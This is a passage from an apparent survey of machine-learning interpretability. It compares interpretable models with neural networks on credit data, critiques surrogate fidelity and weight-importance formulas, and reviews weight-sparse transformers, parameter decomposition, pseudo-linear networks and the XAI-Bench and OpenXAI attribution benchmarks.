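A simple model can show how much accuracy a more complex one adds. The comparison also needs a measure of readability, and most large studies use model size. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They measured size by counting the non-zero coefficients in linear models and the nodes (questions and final answers) in decision trees. They also limited ordinary trees to six questions per path.

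On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, the methods formed a clear ranking. Explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, did best, and linear models were near the bottom. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, used fewer terms than ordinary regression without a significant loss of accuracy. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, most methods performed about equally well. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

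Billa and colleagues compare model sizes only within a family, because ten coefficients and ten tree nodes don't take the same effort to interpret. Even within a family, models of the same size can differ in how easy they are to interpret. L + B and 10L − 8B both have two non-zero coefficients, but only the first is easy to interpret correctly.

Their study did not include an ordinary neural network, but *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) compared one with logistic regression on eight credit datasets. Accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5. On six datasets, the network was at most 0.02 better. On the other two, the gap was larger. The network scored 0.777 against 0.722 for logistic regression on a Taiwanese dataset, and 0.856 against 0.669 on Give Me Some Credit,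 which has 150,000 applicants. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports a result like that on the six datasets. In a credit-scoring challenge run with data from the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) suggests that the best choice is often the most interpretable model that can still capture the features of interest. By that rule, a lender with data like the six datasets has little reason to train a network and then try to explain it. On Give Me Some Credit, the network has learned something that a weighted sum of the inputs does not express, although an additive model, which the study did not test, might capture part of it. An explanation of that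 network should show what it has learned beyond the weighted sum.

### Fitting a simple model to a network

A simple model can also serve as a surrogate for a network. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the network's outputs. A common measure is R²:

fidelity = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A fidelity of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the network's average output.

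Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined whether a surrogate with high fidelity also captures what makes the network accurate. In one experiment, the models predicted medical insurance costs:

| Model | Fitted to | R² on real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear regression | Real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | The network's outputs | 0.67 |

The surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network but predicted costs worse than a linear regression fitted without using the network. Its high fidelity therefore may not mean that it contained nearly everything the network had learned.

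Part of this result is unavoidable. Linear regression finds the linear model that best fits the real costs in its training data, so no linear surrogate can fit those data better. A linear surrogate therefore cannot show why a network outperforms linear regression, even if its fidelity is high. The size of the gap is more surprising. If all three models were fitted and scored on the same data, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would mean that most of the network's remaining error followed a linear pattern, which a simple correction could have removed. That would be unusual for a well-trained network, so the figure needs replication.

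Eshbaugh also tested fidelity on house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested them on that group and on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest tenth. The network's typical error was lower than the surrogate's in the middle group (0.52 against 0.72) but higher in the richest tenth (0.93 against 0.84). Fidelity therefore did not show that the network had become the worse predictor.

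Fidelity is still the right measure for an auditor who wants to know how a network treats applicants, because the surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes too. But matching outputs does not prove the two models use the same inputs. A surrogate that uses only the bureau's figure for card balance would almost perfectly match a network that uses only the lender's own figure for it. An evaluation should therefore report a surrogate's fidelity alongside the accuracy of both the network and a simple model fitted directly to the data. It should separately test which inputs the network uses.

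### Readable coefficients that explain only part of a decision

Instead of fitting a surrogate afterwards, Medina-Olivares and colleagues build the coefficients into the model, which they call findr:

log odds of default = weighted sum of the inputs + output of a neural network

Without a restriction, the network part could fit effects that the coefficients should capture. During training, findr therefore removes from the network's internal features anything that a weighted sum of the inputs could express. The network part then models only nonlinear effects and interactions between inputs.

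The coefficients are readable, but they may account for only part of the score. The table shows three checks on findr without the optional penalty that makes it fairer between age groups. A sign error is a change that should raise the risk, according to the coefficient, but lowers it in the full model.

| Dataset | Variation in log odds due to the coefficients | Decisions that differ without the network part | Sign errors for the worst input |
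|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 98% | 0.5% | 5% |
| MyHome | 94% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| UK Credit | 75% | 0.0% | 43% |
| Taiwan | 53% | 8.4% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 40% | 3.4% | 22% |

For Thomas and MyHome, the coefficients are nearly a full explanation. In the Taiwanese data, the sign of the worst coefficient predicts the direction in which the full model will move only slightly better than chance. The coefficients explain least on Give Me Some Credit, where the network also adds the most accuracy.

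The 0.0% for UK Credit is limited evidence that the network part doesn't affect lending decisions. A decision counts as different only if the predicted probability of default crosses 50%. Only 4% of these borrowers default, so probably almost no predictions exceed 50%, with or without the network part. A lender who rejects applicants at a lower risk, such as 10%, might see many more differences.

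Medina-Olivares and colleagues also tried the checks on simulated data. The coefficients accounted for 100% of the variation when the true effects were linear, but only 56% when they added curves and interactions. The measure can therefore detect at least large departures from a linear explanation.

### A theory that rejects the reference

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, do not accept linear models or decision trees as interpretable by design. They start from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and derive three conditions:

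- Concept alignment: when a person would say that a concept has increased, the model's measure of it increases too.
- Dependence on concepts: the prediction changes only if one of those concepts changes.
- Tractability: the model combines the concepts in a way the person can reason about.

In their comparison of methods, Barbiero and colleagues mark linear models and decision trees as failing all three conditions. These models rely on inputs that are already human concepts, but nothing in their design guarantees such inputs. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, and the coefficient for one pixel gives no information about a tumour. The other two conditions also refer to concepts, so Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the models fail those as well.

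For images and text, this argument is sound and agrees with Lipton's demand for meaningful inputs. It is also a useful warning about tables where another model has filled in some columns. Barbiero and colleagues asked three models that process images and text to judge the redness of pictures. The models often gave wrong answers, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. If a regression used such a redness score as an input, its coefficient would be easy to read, but the score itself would be unreliable.

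The verdict does not fit a simple model of ordinary loan data. In the model that scores risk as 2 × missed payments, the input has the same meaning in the model as it does for the reader, and nothing else affects the score. The formula also passes the paper's tractability test for linear functions, which requires the value at any point to equal the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For example, the score at 3 is 6, the average of 4 (the score at 2) and 8 (the score at 4). The loan model therefore meets all three conditions. A cross in the paper's comparison means that a method's design does not address a condition, not that every model of that type violates it. Barbiero and colleagues also accept that other assumptions about the user would lead to other verdicts.

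The conditions are too lenient in some respects. The averaging test ignores the number of terms, so a linear model with ten thousand meaningful inputs would pass, although the paper says that no person could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand parts. The model 10L − 8B would also pass. The linear layer in one of the paper's interpretable language models predicts 2,000 pieces of text from 623 concepts and has about 1.2 million coefficients. A regression with five familiar and weakly correlated inputs is a better reference point for readability, even though its design doesn't guarantee any of the three conditions.

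## Testing whether a network's parameters can be read directly

A model is directly readable if people can understand its parameters without further analysis, like the 2 in a loan model that scores risk as 2 × missed payments. A neural network also computes with weights and sums, but nobody can read an ordinary network's weights in this way.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. Suppose one unit of a loan network contributes this to the risk score:

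3 × ReLU(2 × missed payments + card balance − 1)

Now multiply the unit's incoming weights and its constant (the bias) by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

0.3 × ReLU(20 × missed payments + 10 × card balance − 10)

Both versions add the same amount to every applicant's score because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), but the weight on missed payments is 2 in one version and 20 in the other. A regression coefficient also depends on units of measurement, which a reader can look up, but the scale of a hidden unit is arbitrary.

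This exchange is not exact in networks that use smoother functions. It still works inside a language model's attention heads, which move information by multiplying activations by two matrices in turn. Multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the result unchanged.

The other obstacle is that one weight can serve many purposes. Single units can respond to several concepts, and a suspected reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each weight then passes on part of a mixture. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) notes that a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A correct account of what a weight does in one task may therefore be wrong for another.

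### Two formulas for reading importance from weights

Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its incoming and outgoing weights but not their product. Two older methods for networks with one hidden layer start from these products. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to unit j, and cⱼ the weight from unit j to the output. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, give both formulas:

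connection weight of input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

Garson's importance of input i = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼcⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼcⱼ| )

The connection-weight method adds up the products with their signs. Garson's algorithm, from 1991, ignores the signs and calculates each input's share of every unit, then divides the result by the total for all inputs to give a percentage.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how far the methods can diverge:

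h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

| Input | Product through h₁ | Product through h₂ | Connection weight | Garson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2/3 + 2/2 = 1.67, or 83% |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 + 0/2 = 0.33, or 17% |

By connection weights, x₁ has no importance at all. By Garson's algorithm, it is by far the more important input.

If we remove the ReLU from both units, the output becomes (2x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − 1) = x₂ + 1. Then x₁ has no effect, so the connection weights are right. Mendez and colleagues show that, without nonlinear functions, any network of this kind is a linear regression whose coefficients are its connection weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert explain in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* why Garson's algorithm fails here. When an input raises the output through one unit and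 lowers it through another, the effects should cancel, but the algorithm adds their absolute values.

With the ReLU in place, x₁ does matter:

| x₁ | Output without ReLU (x₂ = 0) | Output with ReLU (x₂ = 0) | Output with ReLU (x₂ = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is 0 and decreases it when x₂ is −3, in both cases only over part of the range, so no single number can describe its effect. Garson's figure of 83% is correctly nonzero, but the algorithm would give the same figure without the ReLU, when the correct figure is 0%.

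Neither formula uses the constants. If we change the −1 in h₂ to −10, that unit stays at zero until x₁ exceeds 5. Below that point the output is ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), so x₁ has twice the effect of x₂ whenever 2x₁ + x₂ is positive, but the connection weight of x₁ is still 0.

In Garson's formula, the outgoing weight cⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so a unit that barely affects the output counts as much as the most influential one. Some researchers therefore use a version that multiplies each unit's shares by the size of its outgoing weight, as in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*. In our example, this version also gives x₁ 83%. But if we multiply the weights into h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the figure rises to 97%, even though the network still computes the same function.

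### Two simulations with opposite results

Because ecologists used these methods widely, researchers tried to find out which was best. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that an earlier comparison of eight methods had used real data, where the true importance of each input was unknown. They simulated data with known relationships, trained networks on them and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for the connection weights method and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm, the most common method in the ecological literature, came last.

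Eleven years later, Fischer (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*. Fischer argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings and ran a simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in every simulated sample.

The small network above suggests how such a reversal is possible. If each input consistently moves the output in one direction, a trained network behaves much like a regression, and the signs of the connection weights are useful. If an input raises the output in one range and lowers it in another, signed products can cancel and hide its influence. Which method performs best may therefore depend on the relationships researchers choose to simulate. Simulations of this kind, including those in both studies, are also limited because an input's importance in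 the data is not always its importance in the trained network.

Kingston and colleagues generated a series in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise. A network with only those three inputs and no hidden units had connection weights of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. A second network, which received the last 15 values and had two hidden units, predicted equally well, with an error of 0.542 against the first network's 0.544. But its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are not in the true formula.

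Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship. However, the two networks' outputs almost coincided on a plot, so the larger network may instead have depended on those two inputs much less than its connection weights suggest. Changing the inputs and watching the output would have distinguished between these explanations, which the weights alone could not do. The documentation for the NeuralNetTools software package, *Variable importance using connection weights*, warns users not to compare scores between different models.

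Newer tests remove weights instead of using formulas. Setting an incoming weight to zero has the same effect on the output whether or not the unit has been rescaled, so the unit's arbitrary scale no longer matters. A single weight can still serve many purposes, a problem some researchers try to solve by changing how they train the network.

### Training most weights to be zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per unit, training favours solutions that do not spread one concept over many units.

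To compare these models with ordinary (dense) ones, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. When they compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of performance on the tasks.

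The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, few enough to follow by hand:

1. One unit in an early layer becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another unit becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

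The two units and the parts of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The explanation covers only the nine that matter for this task.

In another case, reading a circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs. One model decides whether to close one list or two nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in the complete model, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones. Lee and colleagues require findings to be predictive in this way, and a successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit.

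Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for readability. They interpreted just three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The team has not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They have early results from training a sparse model to stand in for an existing dense one, but anyone studying the sparse model would need evidence that it works like the original.

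### A test for one weight at a time

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wanted to know whether a short description can tell us when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text in a model's training data. Their test treats the description as a claim that can fail:

1. **Ablation.** Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record how much its prediction changes at each token, or piece of text.
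2. **Proposed rule.** Collect the places that account for 90% of the change, with eight tokens on each side. A language model reads them and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short programs. One such rule is "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. **Recovery.** Turn the weight back on only where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage disappears.
4. **Inverse.** Turn the weight back on only where the rule does not apply, and measure the same thing.
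5. **Coverage limit.** Reject any rule that applies to no tokens or to more than half of them.
6. **Held-out text.** Keep the best rule and score it again on text that played no part in writing or choosing it.

The damage is the increase in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Write L for the loss of the intact model, L₀ for the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L₊ and L₋ for the losses with the weight on only where the rule applies or only where it does not:

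recovery = 1 − (L₊ − L) / (L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₋ − L) / (L₀ − L)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If the weight is on only where the rule applies, the loss is 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. If the weight is on only where the rule does not apply, the loss is 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, so the weight passes.

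The coverage limit is necessary because without it the rule "every token" would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, despite being an empty description. The limit also keeps random rules from passing. A rule that applies to a random 40% of tokens recovers about 40% of the damage and scores about 0.4, so with coverage capped at half, random rules score about 0.5 at most.

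The score does not penalise a rule for covering tokens where the weight has no effect, because turning the weight back on there changes nothing. Suppose a weight matters only at *import* and *from*. The rule "any word in lower case" would get the same perfect score as a rule that named only those two words, provided it applied to no more than half of the text, the limit Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used throughout. Testing with a stricter limit would show how many of the passing rules are specific as well as sufficient.

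### What the pass rates mean

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from four models. One was a sparse model from Gao and colleagues. Drori (2026) trained the next two, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, on simple stories. The fourth was Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with about 70 million parameters. The robust rate counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text is at least 0.75 and reliably above the score an uninterpretable weight would get.

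| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The test needs new text because, as the column for the same text shows, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed interpretable when the rules were written and scored on the same passages, but almost none of those weights passed the robust test. Scores for the sparse models were mostly stable from sample to sample, with real differences between weights accounting for about 85–90% of the variation. In Pythia, this figure was 47%, so more than half of the variation depended on which text the researchers happened to use. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, similarly asks people who read a network's activations to state which population of inputs a reading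 describes and how much it changes when they draw the inputs again.

The paper's abstract reports that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, but this range doesn't match any column of the table. The closest result is for weights whose removal noticeably raises the loss, where the paper reports 20–30% in one place and "roughly a quarter" in another. The figures for the share of all nonzero weights are 15.0% and 9.6%.

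The paper also says that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if we count the zeros, which do nothing. In the model from Gao and colleagues, about 99% of the weights are zero. Adding the explained 15% of the remaining 1% gives 99.15%, but nearly all of this figure comes from zeros that need no explanation, and 85% of the nonzero weights are still unexplained.

Absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing that language model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The comparison between sparse and dense models is therefore better supported than any single percentage.

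Some weights fail because the rules are too limited to describe what they do. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, since a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83. The rules cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight that responds to that idea would probably fail even if its role were simple.

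A weight can pass the test without being as readable as a regression coefficient. A coefficient gives the direction and size of an effect. The rule "*import* or *from*" describes when a weight matters, but not which predictions the weight makes more likely or by how much.

### Splitting weights into readable pieces

Sparse training does not help with the dense models that people already use. Parameter decomposition leaves such a model as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece calculates one weighted sum of the incoming activations and passes it on to the next activations in fixed proportions. Since there are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, they train the pieces to meet four conditions:

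- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- The pieces that don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third condition is the most demanding. It rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for every sentence in the training data, built to give the right output for that sentence and marked as irrelevant to all others. It would reproduce the model's behaviour on the training data perfectly and use one piece at a time, but it would reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails the third condition because leaving some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces in place would disturb the output. Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial because it enforces the condition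 partly by searching for the combinations of removals that disturb the output most.

They applied it to the 24 main weight matrices of their small language model, which has four layers. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972, of which 205 on average mattered at each token. When they ran it separately with between half and four times as much room, the number of pieces in use hardly changed. This suggests that the pieces reflect something about the model, since a method that just filled the available space would have used more pieces when given more room.

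The evidence that these pieces fully explain the model is weaker:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column compares the loss with the original model's progress during training. With only the important pieces, the model predicts text as well as the original did after 12% of its training. By this measure, the supposedly unimportant pieces account for much of what the model learned late in training.

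Deliberate attacks did more harm than random removal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. The third condition therefore does not hold strictly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an attacker can exploit tiny effects in parts of the network that are practically inactive, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

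### A rival method and a larger model

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues compared the adversarial method with one of their own on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. Their method ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature of the model's activations. It learns from the matrix's output, while the adversarial method learns mainly from the output of the whole model.

One test checks whether a piece is active on inputs that have something in common. A language model sees four examples on which the piece is active and one example from another piece, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

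| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On Qwen-3-8B, the pieces from the adversarial method were almost indistinguishable from random groupings. Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured whether that feature changed more than others. With their method, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method, which is slightly worse than random.

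These results conflict with those of Bushnaq and colleagues, whose pieces did about as well on a similar intruder test as those from standard methods for decomposing activations. The method may not work on deeper networks. Cao and colleagues suggest that its training signal weakens as it travels back from the model's output, but when they added a signal at the matrix itself, the score on Qwen-3-8B rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. Cao and colleagues may also have trained the method less well than its inventors would have. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the main matrices of their model together, and they wrote a long guide to choosing the training settings.

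One matrix per model is a small sample. A simpler variant that Cao and colleagues tested scored 0.60 on the matrix from Qwen-3-8B but only 0.29 on the one from Gemma-2-2B. If both teams decomposed the same small model and the same large model, we could tell whether the method or the training was at fault.

The intruder test cannot establish which decomposition is more faithful, because pieces can be active on coherent groups of inputs without being the parts that the network uses. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that pieces survive removal in any combination, because it did not improve their results. Their removal experiment provides some of the missing evidence, but it does not rule out the lookup-table problem as directly as an adversarial test would.

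### Networks that end in a readable sum

Another approach is to build the network so that at least its last step resembles a regression. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* calls such models pseudo-linear and presents a type called PiNets. A PiNet examines the input x and produces a coefficient πᵢ(x) for each readable feature zᵢ, such as the brightness of a pixel. It then calculates

prediction = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

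where a is a constant. The triangle detectors described earlier were PiNets. Their coefficients are aligned by construction, so the explanation cannot disagree with the final calculation.

Unlike the coefficients of a linear regression, a PiNet's coefficients vary with the input. An ordinary neural network produces them, and its weights are no easier to read than usual. The paper describes PiNets as moving the black box from the features to the coefficients.

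The guarantee therefore does not ensure that the coefficients show what the prediction depends on. The loan model's score is 2m, where m is the number of missed payments. One pseudo-linear network could give m a coefficient of 2 and the card balance, c, a coefficient of 0. Another could give m a coefficient of 0 and c a coefficient of 2m/c. Since (2m/c) × c = 2m, both networks produce the same score for every applicant whose card balance is not 0. For an applicant with m = 1 and c = 1, the first network's coefficients attribute the whole score to missed payments, while the second's attribute it all to the card balance.

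The triangle experiment shows that training can produce such arbitrary coefficients. The coefficients were nearly meaningless in the version that used a very simple component to produce them. Versions whose component preserved the layout of the image produced much better coefficients, and showing the network the correct pixels for just 25 training images improved them further.

A more demanding prediction task may also help. In one experiment, a PiNet learned to predict how much of a satellite image was under water, using only the total flooded area of each training image as a label. Its coefficients formed a rough map of the flood. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their overlap with hand-drawn maps was 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a similar network trained on such maps. To predict the area precisely, the PiNet had to distinguish water from land across the whole image, whereas a classifier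 only needs a total that falls on the right side of a threshold.

Even when a PiNet's coefficients are sensible, they do not predict how the output will change when an input changes. Integrated Gradients has the same limitation. The model that stops counting after two missed payments gives 2 points to an applicant with four missed payments, which a pseudo-linear network could express as 0.5 × 4. A fifth missed payment would not add half a point, because the coefficient would fall to 0.4 and the total would still be 0.4 × 5 = 2.

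## Building tests with a known answer from simple statistical models

A researcher who writes the rule behind a dataset knows which inputs matter. This makes it possible to test an attribution method in four steps:

1. Generate inputs from a known distribution and calculate the outcomes with a known rule.
2. Train a network to predict the outcomes.
3. Run the method on the network.
4. Score its attributions against the rule.

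The simulation by Olden and colleagues followed this recipe. In a recent version, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 5,000 examples with 20 inputs, of which only five affect the outcome. The outcome is one of three classes. Each class has its own weighted sum of the five inputs, and the class with the largest sum, after a little added noise, is the right answer. The true importance of an input is its share of the sum for that class:

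share of input j = |wⱼ(xⱼ − averageⱼ)| / Σₖ |wₖ(xₖ − averageₖ)|

Suppose only two inputs matter, with weights 2 and −1, and an example is 1 above average on the first and 3 above average on the second. Their shares are then 2/5 and 3/5. The 15 noise inputs should always get a share of zero. On the simplest rule, the trained network classified 92.1% of the test examples correctly.

### XAI-Bench

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, introduced a suite of such datasets called XAI-Bench. In its main experiments, the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same correlation between every pair. The outcome follows one of four rules:

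| Rule | How the outcome depends on the inputs |
|---|---|
| Linear | A weighted sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| Piecewise linear | The same weights if the inputs add up to more than 0, and the reverse order otherwise |
| Piecewise constant | Each input adds an amount that jumps at certain thresholds |
| Non-linear additive | A sum of curves, such as absolute values and cosines |

XAI-Bench departs from the recipe in the last step by scoring attributions against the trained network instead of the rule. It uses the known distribution to fill in missing inputs. In the first loan example, the evaluator knows that when the card balance is 1, missed payments have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With real data, an evaluator could only estimate this distribution, often from very few similar applicants. Because Liu and colleagues knew it exactly, they could calculate the network's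 observational Shapley values and measure how closely each method's scores correlated with them. Their other four metrics measure what happens when inputs change or disappear. One of these, monotonicity, tests whether inputs added in order of their scores have effects in the same order.

The table shows results for a network trained on the non-linear additive rule, with a correlation of 0.5 between inputs. LIME fits a linear surrogate around one example, SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for correlated inputs, and breakDown picks inputs one at a time by their effect on the output.

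| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.517 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.525 |

SHAPR unsurprisingly scores best on Shapley values, because it estimates the same quantity that the metric uses as the truth. Monotonicity hardly separates any method from random scores, and the method that scores best on it ranks last on the other metric.

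### Mesomorphic networks on XAI-Bench

In June 2026, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used XAI-Bench to test mesomorphic networks, which, like PiNets, produce new regression coefficients for each example. Hammer and colleagues first trained two versions on a rule simple enough to check by hand:

y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + noise

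The true effect of raising x₁ slightly is 1 + x₂, so it differs from one example to the next. The second version had an extra training penalty, which requires the coefficients for one example to predict the network's output for similar examples. The first three rows compare the coefficients at one test point:

| | Truth | Original network | Network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
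| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Average squared error on test data | 0.010 (best possible) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

Both networks correctly predict about 0.6 at this point. But the original network puts almost all of the prediction into the constant, so a reader would conclude that neither input matters.

On XAI-Bench, Hammer and colleagues compared the two versions with LIME and SHAP, which they applied to an ordinary network. Their main metric is the squared error an explanation makes when it predicts how the output responds to small changes in the inputs:

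| Rule | Random | LIME | SHAP | Original network | Network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Non-linear | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Piecewise | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |

The penalty has a real advantage, but this comparison overstates it. The metric measures nearly the same thing as the penalty, so the network was in effect trained for this test. LIME and SHAP were also harder to apply well, because the ordinary network they explained had not been trained to behave almost linearly around each example. When the metric was correlation with Shapley values, the penalised network only matched LIME on the linear rule (both 0.89) and the piecewise rule (0.81 against LIME's 0.82).

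On the non-linear rule, every method's correlation with Shapley values was close to the random score of 0.07, and SHAP scored 0.09. Liu and colleagues had reported 0.810 for SHAP on a rule of the same type. The two studies used different networks and may have differed in other settings. They also calculated the faithfulness metric differently, since random explanations scored 0.002 on it in the original study and more than 0.5 in the new one. Scores from papers that cite XAI-Bench are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

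### OpenXAI

OpenXAI, by Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, includes a test in which the model itself is simple. They fit a logistic regression to a real dataset, run an attribution method on it and compare the ranking of inputs with the ranking of the coefficients. These are the results for a dataset of home-equity loans:

| Method | Share of top inputs in common | Share in common and in the same position |
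|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 |

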